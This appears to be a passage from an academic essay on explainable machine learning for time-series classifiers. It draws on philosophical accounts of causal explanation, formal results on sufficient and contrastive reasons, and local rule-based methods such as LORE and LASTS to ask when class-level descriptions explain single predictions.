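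*Explanation and Laws* (Bird, 1999) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours. Jones ate a pound of arsenic and died within 24 hours, but a bus killed him before the arsenic could. The general statement about arsenic is true and applies to Jones, but it does not explain his death. Similarly, in the program that checks for the late drop first, the drop determines the prediction before the rise and the peak can affect it.

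A neural network may instead combine the evidence for all three patterns at once. This is closer to an example in Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), in which two bullets from a firing squad go through a man's heart simultaneously. Mackie observes that we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either bullet caused his death.

The answer is clearer when one condition contributes to both sufficient causes. In another of Mackie's examples, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so it caused the defeat. Similarly, if the black box returned "fault" for (A and B) or (A and C), removing A, the early rise, would change the label even when all three patterns were present. The rule "A and B, therefore fault" would be correct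 for this black box too, so an engineer who knows only that rule cannot predict what removing the rise will do.

### Listing every way to get the label

The researcher could extract the full rule, "(A and B) or C, therefore fault". It covers all 100 recordings without error, but a reader cannot tell from the rule alone which part applies to a given recording. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis lists this as one way an explanation can be unsatisfactory. Information about an event's causes may be true and substantial but "unduly disjunctive", meaning that the possibilities it leaves open are too different from one another.

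Lewis also gives an example of why an "or" statement is a poor candidate for a cause. Suppose someone strikes a match in the evening and it lights. It is then true that the match was "struck in the evening or twirled in the morning", but it would be absurd to count this as a cause besides the striking.

If a class description has only three patterns, an engineer can look at the recording, find a late drop but no early rise, and conclude that the drop was responsible. But if the recording has all three patterns, the engineer can't tell by looking at it which of them the black box used. Finding the responsible pattern is also much harder when the description is long, like STELLE's for Epilepsy.

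### Errors and averages

A surrogate tree that tests only for A and B labels the 25 recordings that have only a late drop as "normal". The black box gave them a different label, so the tree's path ("no early rise, therefore normal") does not explain the black box's predictions.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) notes that earlier studies of what makes an explanation good, such as those of simplicity and breadth, leave out fidelity because they assume that the explanation is true. We cannot assume this for surrogates. The path for the late-drop recordings is simple and easy to understand, but that does not help when the label is wrong.

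Averages in a class description can mislead even when the surrogate makes no errors. The position in "a peak near time 70" may be an average over a wide cluster, as with the rises in the published ECG200 rules. If a recording peaks at reading 58, an engineer might conclude that the description does not apply, or might mistake a small bump at reading 71 for the important peak.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that explanations of trained models are statistics that summarise a function, and warns that people often misread even simple statistics. For example, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but some people read it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. "A peak near time 70" can be misread in a similar way, because it is a correct average for the class but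 sounds like a fact about each recording.

### Why this label and not another?

People often ask why a model returned one label instead of a particular alternative. To see why a rule for one class may not answer this, suppose the black box has a third label, "wear", for recordings with an early rise but neither a high peak nor a late drop. Its rules are now:

- (A and B) or C: fault
- A without B or C: wear
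- Anything else: normal

Suppose the black box returns "fault" for a recording with an early rise and a high peak but no late drop. It returned "fault" rather than "wear" because of the peak, since "wear" recordings also have an early rise. Removing only the peak would change the prediction to "wear". It returned "fault" rather than "normal" because of the early rise, and removing only the rise would change the prediction to "normal". The rule "early rise and high peak, therefore fault" includes both patterns, but we need the rules for the other classes to work out which pattern rules out which class.

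Lewis illustrates such questions with his 1979 trip to Melbourne. If someone asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, a good answer is that Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that doesn't answer the question, because it would have been a reason to visit any of the others too.

The comparison can also be with the same engine at an earlier time. Suppose its recordings have always had an early rise, and the black box, using the original two labels, returned "normal" until last week. The early rise cannot explain the change, so the new high peak is the better explanation. Someone comparing this engine with others that have high peaks but no early rise would cite the early rise instead. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the causal field. In his example, exposure to radiation may explain why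 a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that some explanations do not need such a comparison. He also argues that researchers should consider comparisons between models and between datasets, not just between inputs. For instance, an engineer might ask why a new version of the classifier returns "fault" for a recording that the old version labelled "normal". Class descriptions of both versions could help to answer that.

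### Explaining a pattern and explaining an event

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes Carl Hempel's influential account, in which we explain something by deriving it from true statements that include at least one law of nature. The account covers both regularities, such as how light bends in water, and single events, such as how one oar looked on one occasion. If the account were right, a correct class rule would explain every prediction it covers, at least if we treat the rule as a law, because we could derive the label from the rule and the fact that the recording has an early rise and a high peak.

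Wesley Salmon's best-known counterexample is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so we can correctly derive that he will not, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon concluded that irrelevant details are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The engine classifier's rule "A and C, therefore fault" includes such a detail: the rule is always correct, but the early rise contributes nothing to the prediction.

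Mackie's analysis helps identify what a class rule leaves out. Suppose experts find that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit started the fire only because there was also flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. These conditions were sufficient together, and the short-circuit was a necessary part of the set. The set itself was unnecessary, because the fire could have started in another way. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. An early rise has the same relation to the label "fault".

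A general claim such as "early rises lead to 'fault'" therefore needs only the existence of some set of conditions in which the rise plays a necessary part. According to Mackie, a claim about a single case usually implies more:

- The early rise was present in this recording.
- The other conditions it needs, here a high peak, were present too.
- No other sufficient condition, here a late drop, was present.

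The class rule provides none of these facts about the recording. A reader can check the recording for the rise and the peak, but has no reason to look for the late drop, because the rule "A and B, therefore fault" does not include it.

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causes, and that explaining a kind of event means giving information that is true of the causes of many such events. Most struck matches light for much the same reasons, so explaining why matches light in general largely explains why one match did. Similarly, a class description explains more about a single prediction when the classifier's reasons are more alike across the class. If 95 of the 100 recordings had only A and B, the rule would usually give the right reason, but with 60 it often does not.

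### Watson's three challenges

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies this debate to trained models. He imagines a patient, Jack, whom an accurate model has diagnosed with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want to know why the model returned this diagnosis rather than another. For Watson, a local explanation answers that question for one input, and a global explanation has to answer it for every input. The rule "A and B, therefore fault" does not meet this demanding standard.

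Watson takes three conditions for a causal explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. The explanation must be at least approximately accurate, including about the facts of the case. It must imply the actual outcome, given those facts. It must also correctly describe some change that would have led to a different outcome.

The rule fails for a recording with only a late drop, because the recording has neither the rise nor the peak that the rule mentions. For a recording with all three patterns, the rule implies the right label but doesn't meet the condition about change, because changing the rise or the peak doesn't alter the label while the drop remains. Even for the 60 recordings where the rule works well, a reader has to assume that the label would otherwise be "normal".

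The paper's main argument is that most explanation methods have three weaknesses. One is that people do not specify what an explanation should be faithful to. Jack may want to know what in the model led to the diagnosis, or what in his body causes the disease. Even the full rule for the engine classifier answers only the question about the model. A mechanic who wants to know why the engine overheats needs a different kind of investigation.

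Watson also objects that most methods do not estimate how often their explanations are wrong. He wants researchers to put explanations through severe tests, which would probably reveal a flaw if there were one. Counting how many "fault" recordings satisfy the rule does not severely test the claim that the black box labelled them "fault" because of A and B, since the 15 recordings with all three patterns pass. Removing the early rise from each recording would reveal the problem.

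His remaining objection is that most methods produce a fixed result, while people usually understand something by asking further questions. A mechanic who reads the class rule may well want to know what would have happened without the early rise, but cannot find that out from the printed rule.

The mechanic can test how the early rise affects a single prediction by running the classifier on the same recording with and without it. A medical researcher can't do the same with a drug, because no patient can both take it and not take it. A trial shows the drug's average effect, but its effect on one person remains uncertain. Watson notes that being able to run both versions makes causal questions about a model easy to answer in principle, provided that the model does not keep learning, involves no randomness and takes little computation to run. The edited recording may still be physically impossible,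 and then we learn how the model behaves but little about real engines.

### What if the classifier is a small tree?

Supporters of readable models can reply that these problems come from explaining a black box with something else. Suppose the classifier is itself a small decision tree that first tests for a late drop and, if there is none, tests for an early rise and a high peak. Every recording follows exactly one path. A recording with all three patterns follows the path "late drop, therefore fault", which is exactly what the classifier computed. This explanation doesn't rely on an average or on a surrogate that could be wrong. On this view, class descriptions fail to explain single predictions only because they approximate the classifier, summarize many recordings or leave some recordings out.

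Such paths also let people check their own case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) mentions that COMPAS can require over 130 variables and that typing errors in them affect its results. A defendant who could see the path to their own score might notice a wrong entry, which a description of the class "high risk" would not reveal. The paper adds that readable models do not necessarily create trust, but let people decide whether to trust them. Someone who reads a path may reasonably decide not to trust the model.

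I think this reply is right about what the classifier computed, but it leaves some questions about the prediction open.

A different tree could test for the early rise and the high peak first, and for the late drop only if one of them is missing. The two trees return the same label for every recording. But for a recording with all three patterns, the path in the second tree is "early rise, high peak, therefore fault". This path describes the computation correctly, but a mechanic could easily conclude, wrongly, that the label would have been "normal" without the early rise.

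To find this out, the mechanic has to go through the tree again as if the rise were absent. This is easy with three tests but much harder with large trees like those for FordA. Paths can also include conditions that the label does not depend on.

The explanation also comes from both the tree and the recording. With only a list of the tree's rules for "fault", the mechanic still can't tell which of them applied. So the reply shows that a complete and exact model can explain each of its predictions, but not that a class description alone can.

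A surrogate that matched the black box on every possible recording, including edited ones, could achieve nearly as much. It would correctly predict the effect of removing any pattern, and only the order or method of the black box's computation would remain unknown. But fidelity on a test set is much weaker evidence than that, as the peak and fall models show.

### What class descriptions are good for

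Class descriptions can reveal shortcuts that are hard to notice in single predictions. Watson describes a model that predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and gave a lower risk to those with a history of asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention improved their chances. The model's predictions were accurate for that hospital, but they could be disastrous in one that used them to decide who needs intensive care. A doctor might not question a low score for one asthmatic patient, who could be young or only mildly ill, but would be surprised by a general rule that asthma lowers the risk.

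Descriptions also help engineers compare models. Suppose two engine classifiers are equally accurate, but one returns "fault" for (A and B) or C and the other only for C. Before installing either classifier, an engineer with both descriptions could predict that only the second would miss every fault if sudden drops (C) no longer occurred.

Such predictions can also test the descriptions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that may use gender directly or may use professions as a proxy for it. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both interpretations, so to decide which one to act on, they have to test the model on unfamiliar inputs for which the two interpretations predict different results.

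Experts can compare class descriptions with what they already know. *Guided by Stars* gives this as an advantage of temporal logic formulas, and adds that they can be used to monitor a system's later behaviour. A mechanic might recognise an early rise followed by a high peak as a typical sign of a blocked coolant pipe, but find no physical reason for the late drop. The drop would then be worth investigating, since it could come from how someone switched off the sensor.

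Finally, a class description can suggest what to test in a single recording. An engineer cannot try removing every combination of 100 readings, but can try removing all seven combinations of three patterns. Even an incomplete description can help. If the engineer removes both the early rise and the high peak and the black box still returns "fault", something the rule does not mention must be enough to produce the label.

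## What has been proved about global and instance-level explanations?

In the engine example, removing patterns from a recording showed what its label depended on. Researchers in formal explainable AI turn such tests into definitions precise enough to support theorems. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use these definitions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* to compare explanations of single predictions with explanations of a whole model. Their theorems are about sets of features, not class rules, but the same definitions clarify what we can infer from a class rule about one prediction.

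### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be the model, x an input whose label we want to explain, z any other input, and S a set of features. Bassan and colleagues mostly assume that every feature is either present or absent.

| Type of reason | Condition on S | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Local sufficient | For every z, f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) | Keeping S as it is in x fixes the label, whatever values the other features take |
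| Global sufficient | For every x and every z, f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) | The values of S fix the label of every input |
| Local contrastive | For some z, f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) | Changing only features in S can change the label of x |
| Global contrastive | For every x there is a z with f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) | Changing only features in S can change the label of any input |

A reason is minimal if it no longer works when we remove any one of its features. The engine classifier returns "fault" for (A and B) or C, where A is an early rise, B is a high peak and C is a late drop. Here are its minimal local reasons.

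| Patterns present | Label | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Fault | {C} and {A, B} | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| A and B | Fault | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| C only | Fault | {C} | {C} |
| A only | Normal | {B, C} | {B} and {C} |

In the last row, the label is "normal" because B and C are absent. If there is no high peak and no late drop, the label is "normal" whether or not there is an early rise.

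The only minimal global sufficient reason is {A, B, C}. We cannot leave out A, because it decides the label when B is present and C is not. Likewise, B decides the label when A is present and C is not, and C decides it whenever A and B are not both present. The global reason is correct, but an engineer learns from it only that the classifier uses all three patterns. It does not show that a late drop is enough by itself, or that an early rise is not.

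A class rule such as "A and B, therefore fault" is a different kind of global statement. It is closer to what *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) calls a global sufficient reason *for a class*, which is a formula that is true only of inputs that the model assigns to that class. The paper leaves the complexity of finding such formulas to future work.

A rule that holds for every possible input gives one local sufficient reason for each prediction it covers. Suppose the rule is "A and B, therefore fault". If a recording has both patterns and we keep them, the rule still applies whatever else we change, so {A, B} is a sufficient reason for that prediction. The reason need not be minimal, because a correct rule can include an unnecessary pattern, as "A and C, therefore fault" would if A alone were enough. The rule also does not give us the other sufficient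 reasons, and we need those to determine which changes would alter the label.

This argument holds only if the rule is true for every possible input, so a surrogate's rule with a fidelity of 0.89 does not guarantee a sufficient reason for any prediction.

### One global reason, many local ones

Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, provided it does not give every input the same label. The main step is to show that if two sets of features are both globally sufficient, the features they share are sufficient too.

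If two inputs x and z agree on the features shared by S and T, we can build a third input that matches x on S and z on T. This input must get the same label as x, because S is sufficient, and the same label as z, because T is sufficient. So x and z have the same label, which means the shared features alone are sufficient. A model therefore cannot have two different minimal sufficient reasons, because the features they share would form a smaller one.

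The argument does not apply to local reasons. For the recording with all three patterns, {C} and {A, B} are both sufficient and share no patterns. The set {A, B} determines the label only when both patterns are present, so we can conclude nothing from it about a mixed input that lacks one of them.

A single prediction can have a huge number of local reasons. Suppose a classifier checks for ten patterns and returns "fault" if at least five are present. If a recording contains all ten, any five are enough to guarantee that result, but four are too few, so there are 252 minimal sufficient reasons of five patterns each. With 20 patterns and a threshold of ten, there are 184,756. Bassan and colleagues show that in the worst case the number grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

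The single global reason consists of every feature that can change the label of at least one input when only that feature is changed. All other features are redundant for every input. For a network that reads 96 points of a heartbeat, the global reason may well include all 96.

The proof also assumes that the mixed input is possible. This assumption matters for the peak model and the fall model, which always agreed on the test engines because an early peak and a late fall occurred together. If we consider only recordings with both patterns or neither, then {early peak} and {late fall} are each globally sufficient and minimal, so the minimal sufficient set is not unique. It is unique only if we also allow recordings with one pattern but not the other.

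### Hitting sets

A hitting set for a list of sets contains at least one member of each. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for the local contrastive reasons of all inputs.

A set of features S is globally sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason of an input x, we can change the label of x by changing only features outside S, so S is not globally sufficient. Conversely, if S is not globally sufficient, then two inputs agree on S but have different labels. The features on which they differ form a contrastive reason for either input, and none of those features is in S.

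In the paper's example, the local contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature is in all three sets, so a set that shares a feature with each of them needs at least two features. {2, 4} works because feature 2 is in the first two sets and feature 4 is in the last two. However, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also work, although the global reason is supposed to be unique.

The example illustrates hitting sets, but no real model could produce this list. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes a label, then changing them one at a time must change the label at one of the steps, so {1} or {2} is a contrastive reason by itself for some input. Every set on a real list therefore contains a feature that is also on the list by itself. The hitting set must include all these single features and needs nothing else, so there is only one answer. If {2} and {4} were also on the example's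 list, that answer would be {2, 4}. For the engine classifier, the list includes {A}, {B} and {C}, which again gives {A, B, C}.

Conversely, a smallest global contrastive reason is a smallest hitting set for all the local sufficient reasons. The engine classifier has two such sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. An engineer who can change the early rise and the late drop can reverse any label, whereas changing the rise and the peak does not change the label of a recording with a late drop.

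A similar result holds for single predictions. The minimal sufficient reasons for a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. For the recording with all three patterns, the contrastive reasons are {A, C} and {B, C}. C alone hits both sets, and so do A and B together, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {C} and {A, B}. A complete list of the ways to change a label therefore determines every sufficient reason for it.

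### How hard is it to find the smallest reason?

Bassan and colleagues compare how the work of finding a smallest sufficient reason grows with the size of the model. Polynomial-time work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If a problem is NP-complete, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If a problem is coNP-complete, a program can quickly check a "no" answer from a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. For these, even checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient can be coNP-complete.

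| Model | Smallest local sufficient reason | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision trees, the global task is easier than the local one because there is only one minimal reason. A program can find it by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, in any order. To check whether the remaining features are enough, it compares every pair of leaves that have different labels. The features are enough if the two paths in every pair conflict on at least one of them. A tree with 21 leaves, like the event-count trees for FordA, has at most 210 such pairs. In the local task, the program may have to find the smallest of exponentially many minimal reasons.

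For linear models, the order is reversed. The engine classifier can be written as a linear model that gives 1 point for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and returns "fault" for at least 2 points. For a recording with all three patterns, we first keep the feature with the most points, which is C. This guarantees 2 points, so {C} is the smallest local reason. The same method works for any linear model because each feature's contribution to a given score is known.

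To find out whether A matters globally, we have to check whether the other features can add up to exactly 1, in which case A's point decides the label. This is easy with three features. With many, it becomes subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total. The hard cases have weights with many digits, because a program can tabulate all possible totals when the weights are small whole numbers.

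These gaps depend on standard but unproved assumptions. If P equalled NP, every task in the table would take polynomial time. The gap between the two neural network tasks also requires Σ₂ᵖ to be larger than coNP, which most researchers believe.

The table describes worst cases, which may not matter for a small tree. A path with five conditions has only 32 subsets, so a program can try them all. An explanation that is easier to find is also not necessarily more useful. The global reason for a tree is easy to find because there is only one, but it may include every feature in the tree.

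For all three kinds of model, it is easy to check whether a feature is necessary for a single prediction, meaning that every sufficient reason includes it. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the label. With yes-or-no features, a mechanic can check this by switching the feature and running the model once more. For the recording with all three patterns, no single change alters the label, so none of the patterns is necessary.

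### Allowing a few exceptions

A global reason must include a feature even if it matters for only one input in a million. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore study a weaker requirement. They fix a set of features S at an input's values, draw the other features at random given those values, and measure how often the label stays the same, averaged over all inputs. S is sufficient if this average reaches a chosen threshold.

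Suppose each of the three engine patterns is present in half of all recordings, independently of the others.

| Patterns kept | Label stays the same |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | 62.5% |
| {C} | 81.25% |
| {A, C} | 87.5% |
| {B, C} | 87.5% |
| {A, B, C} | 100% |

For {A, C}, the label can change only when A is present and C is absent, which is true of a quarter of recordings. In those recordings the label depends on B, and a new random draw of B changes the label half the time, so 12.5% of all labels change.

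At a threshold of 80%, {C} is the only minimal reason. It is more informative than {A, B, C} because it identifies the most influential pattern. At 85%, there are two minimal reasons, {A, C} and {B, C}, so the global reason is no longer unique. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the number of minimal global reasons can grow as fast as the worst-case number of local reasons.

Keeping more features never lowers the global average, so a program can still find a minimal reason by leaving out features one at a time. This doesn't always work for a single prediction. For example, the classifier labels a recording "normal" if its only pattern is an early rise. Redrawing all three patterns gives "normal" 37.5% of the time, but keeping the early rise and redrawing the other two gives it only 25% of the time, because the rise makes "fault" more likely.

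For the weaker requirement, the 2026 paper proves that computing a minimal global reason takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the inputs come from a fixed dataset. For neural networks, the local version of this task remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even then.

This method fails on raw time series readings because exact values rarely repeat. For example, two heartbeats rarely have exactly the same value at point 57. If we keep that value and look for matching heartbeats in the dataset, we usually find only the one we started with, which has the same label. Almost any single reading would therefore count as a global sufficient reason. The method makes more sense for a table of events, where many series share the same entries.

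### Unnecessary conditions in a decision tree

A path in a decision tree is always a sufficient reason, because any input that meets its conditions ends in the same leaf. It is often not a minimal one, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. One of their examples, taken from a textbook, predicts whether someone will read or skip a message:

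- Long: skips.
- Short, new thread: reads.
- Short, follow-up, unknown author: skips.
- Short, follow-up, known author: reads.

For a short follow-up by a known author, the path through the tree has three conditions, but the tree would still return "reads" if the message started a new thread. The minimal reason is "short, known author".

To find the unnecessary conditions, we compare the path with each path that ends in a different label. Our path conflicts with the first path above on length and with the third on author. If we keep at least one condition from each conflict, no input that meets the kept conditions can reach a leaf with the other label. Such a choice is called a hitting set. Here the conflicts are {length} and {author}, so we must keep both conditions and can drop the one on thread.

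Izza and colleagues also give a version that does not list all the paths. It drops one condition at a time, searches the tree for a reachable leaf with a different label, and puts the condition back if it finds one. This takes polynomial time and always gives a minimal reason, though not necessarily the smallest.

The experiments tested trees from two learning programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary condition. The share exceeded 85% for some trees. Removing the unnecessary conditions from a whole Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

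Even trees that researchers had optimised to be small had this problem. In one such tree for tic-tac-toe, a path tests five squares, but two of them are enough to determine the label. The difference is much larger in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease makes 40 tests, some on the same feature, but its minimal reasons contain only five or six features.

A better learning program cannot always prevent this. Suppose a tree has to return "fault" if at least one of ten patterns is present. It tests the patterns one after another, so one path consists of nine absent patterns followed by one that is present. The present pattern is enough to return "fault", so the other nine conditions are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for such a function has a path like this, whatever the order of the tests.

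They conclude that we should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. I think this is too strong, because the full path still correctly lists the tests the tree performed, and shortening it takes little computation. But the results weaken the argument that a readable classifier explains its own predictions. Someone who reads the full path for the short follow-up could easily think that its label depends on the thread.

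The same procedure could shorten the paths of surrogate trees for time series, but it would not widen conditions that are narrower than necessary. In the 2023 rules for ECG200, for example, it would keep the condition "12 to 20 dips" because the number of dips matters, even though "at least 12" leads to the same label. Izza and colleagues leave such widening to future work.

The procedure also normally treats every combination of features as possible, but event counts are not independent, because two separate rises must have something other than a rise between them. Some conditions may therefore be needed only to exclude series that cannot exist. One version of the method can use known constraints, but someone would have to write them down for the events.

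Finally, a shortened path can give only reasons that use patterns tested on the original path. For a recording with all three patterns, an engine tree that tests A and B first would give the reason {A, B} but not {C}, because C is not on the path. Izza and colleagues exclude such reasons on purpose because they want to explain the path, but an engineer who wants to know what would change the label needs those reasons.

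### From features to patterns in time

Raw readings are numbers, not yes-or-no features. Bassan and colleagues (2024) note that many of their results carry over to numbers, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for minimal sufficient reasons for neural networks with numerical inputs. The readings outside the reason can vary only within a set distance of the original input. A verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, checks whether such changes could alter the label. The distance limit excludes wildly unrealistic series, but it also restricts the guarantee to series close to the original.

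A harder problem is that a set of time points does not describe a pattern. The fall model returns "fault" if the temperature drops by at least 2 degrees from one minute to the next between minutes 7 and 11. In the first test recording, it drops from 2 degrees at minute 8 to 0 at minute 9. The minimal sufficient reason is {minute 8, minute 9}. This is correct, but it omits that the *difference* between the two readings matters. If the same drop came a minute later, the reason would be {minute 9, minute 10}, although an engineer would call it the same event.

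Predictions of "normal" are even less informative. Any one reading from minute 7 to minute 11 could create a drop if it were free to take any value, so the reason has to include all five. A reader learns which part of the recording the model checked, but not that a drop was missing there.

In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) give formal explanations of why a sequence of events satisfies or violates a temporal formula. Their logic resembles STL but describes events that do or do not occur at each step, rather than numerical signals. In their example, a delivery robot must eventually answer every request with a delivery and must charge immediately after every low-battery warning.

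Suppose a record of the robot has two steps. A request arrives at each step, the battery is low at the second, and the robot neither delivers nor charges. The low battery at the second step is by itself a sufficient reason for the violation, because the robot has no later step in which to charge. The low battery and the missing delivery at the second step together form one minimal contrastive reason. If the battery were not low and the robot delivered at that step, the record would satisfy the formula.

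Fionda and colleagues proved that the hitting-set relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons also holds here. They tested their program on 3,422 cases from six real event logs, which record processes such as travel expense claims and the treatment of sepsis. The program found a first sufficient reason in about 0.09 seconds on average, but listed all the reasons within the time limit of about ten seconds for only about 30% of cases. Among the sepsis cases it completed, half had at least 24 minimal sufficient reasons and one had 618, so large numbers of local reasons occur in real data as well as in the theoretical worst case.

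The approach could help explain why a recording satisfies a class description written in temporal logic, if someone first converted the signal into events such as "the reading is at least 2 at step 33". The result would explain the description, and it would explain the classifier only if the classifier and the description were the same.

It would also have the same problem with single time points. Suppose the description is "the reading reaches 2 at some point", and a recording has one peak that stays above 2 at steps 33, 34 and 35. Each of these steps is a separate minimal sufficient reason, although a person would see one peak. The only minimal contrastive reason contains all three steps, which in this case matches the peak.

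## Can rules for single predictions fill the gap?

To prove that some readings are a sufficient reason for a label, a program has to show that no possible values of the other readings would change it. Most practical methods instead generate a sample of series similar to the one being explained, run the black box on them and summarise how its output changes. LASTS and PHAR turn the results into if-then rules about one series, while ShapeX and CoLaX score stretches of the series by how much they matter. All four can explain an already trained classifier, whereas STELLE's formulas for single predictions explain the labels it assigns itself.

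### LORE: a rule and the changes that would reverse it

LASTS adapts LORE, a method for tabular data introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's example, a black box refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car.

LORE invents similar applicants with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidates and keeps the most suitable ones. It runs the algorithm once for applicants that the black box also refuses and once for applicants that it accepts. LIME samples at random, so most of its neighbours may get the same label and reveal little about where the label changes. LORE then fits a decision tree to the black box's labels for the invented applicants. The real applicant's path through the tree is the factual rule:

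- At most 25 years old, no job, more than 5,000: refuse.

The counterfactual rules come from paths that end in the opposite label and require few changes:

- Over 25 years old, at most 5,000: grant.
- Works as a clerk, owns a car: grant.

All of these rules describe the tree. If the applicant finds work as a clerk and buys a car, the tree's answer will change, but the answer from the bank's model may not. To find out, someone has to run the bank's model on the changed application.

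### How LASTS builds a rule for one series

Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) present LASTS in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*. Altering a series directly can easily make it unrealistic, so LASTS uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a series into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the series from them. For the synthetic dataset CBF, the encoder compresses 128 readings into two numbers. Changing these two numbers slightly gives a series with a slightly different overall shape, whereas changing the readings one by one would mostly add noise.

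The procedure has five steps:

1. The encoder compresses the series to a point in the space of these numbers.
2. The program draws 10,000 points around it, decodes them and runs the black box on the results. If any get a different label, it halves the search area and repeats until none do. It keeps the closest point found with a different label.
3. It draws 500 new points around *that* point, which lies near the boundary between the labels, and balances the two sides.
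4. It decodes these points and converts each series to letters by averaging equal segments and replacing each average with a letter for its range. It then finds the short strings of letters that best separate the labels.
5. It fits a decision tree to a table that records which strings each series contains. The tree supplies a factual and a counterfactual rule, as in LORE.

An earlier version used LORE's genetic algorithm and shapelets. The final version uses a search that is about ten times as fast, and it replaces shapelets with letter strings because trees based on strings generally had higher fidelity.

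For one heartbeat that the black box labelled "normal", the factual rule requires two subsequences to be present. The counterfactual rule requires the first to be present and the second to be absent, and predicts "premature ventricular contraction", a type of extra heartbeat. LASTS also gives example series from both sides of the boundary, and a map of the points where the heartbeat differs most from its closest counterexample. Unlike a class description, these examples let a doctor look at a similar heartbeat that would have received another label.

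### What the scores for LASTS measure

Spinnato and colleagues first compared versions of LASTS on four datasets, with a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier as black boxes. The final version had a fidelity of 0.98 to 1.00, while single trees for the whole classifier scored between 0.69 and 1.00. The researchers concluded that local trees work better.

This comparison is too easy for LASTS, which builds a new tree for each series and then checks whether that tree gives the same series the right label. A tree with no tests that always returned the label it had to explain would score 1.00. The global tree's score is much more informative because a single tree has to label all the series.

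The precision and coverage of the rules are more informative. The main experiment used 15 datasets, five of them with several channels, and the black box was Rocket, which classifies series using many random filters. The table compares the factual rules with those from a global tree and from Anchor, a method by LIME's developers that searches for a short rule with a precision of at least 95%. The conditions in Anchor's rules apply to individual readings.

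| | LASTS | Global tree | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200, precision | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| ECG200, coverage | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| ECG200, conditions | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GunPoint, precision | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GunPoint, coverage | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GunPoint, conditions | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Coverage here is the share of the 500 synthetic neighbours that satisfy the rule, not the share of a class's real series. Half the neighbours have the other label, so a rule that is always right can cover at most 0.50. A coverage of 0.43 on ECG200 is therefore high, at about 85% of that maximum.

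The counterfactual rules cover far fewer neighbours. On ECG200 they cover 2% of all neighbours, or about ten invented heartbeats, and only 4% of the neighbours with the other label. On Coffee they cover about five neighbours. Such a rule describes one narrow way of changing the label and leaves out nearly all the others.

LASTS produced shorter rules than Anchor on only seven of the 14 datasets where Spinnato and colleagues could run both, although they write that Anchor's rules are considerably longer. They did not finish running Anchor on the fifteenth dataset because it took hours per series on long recordings.

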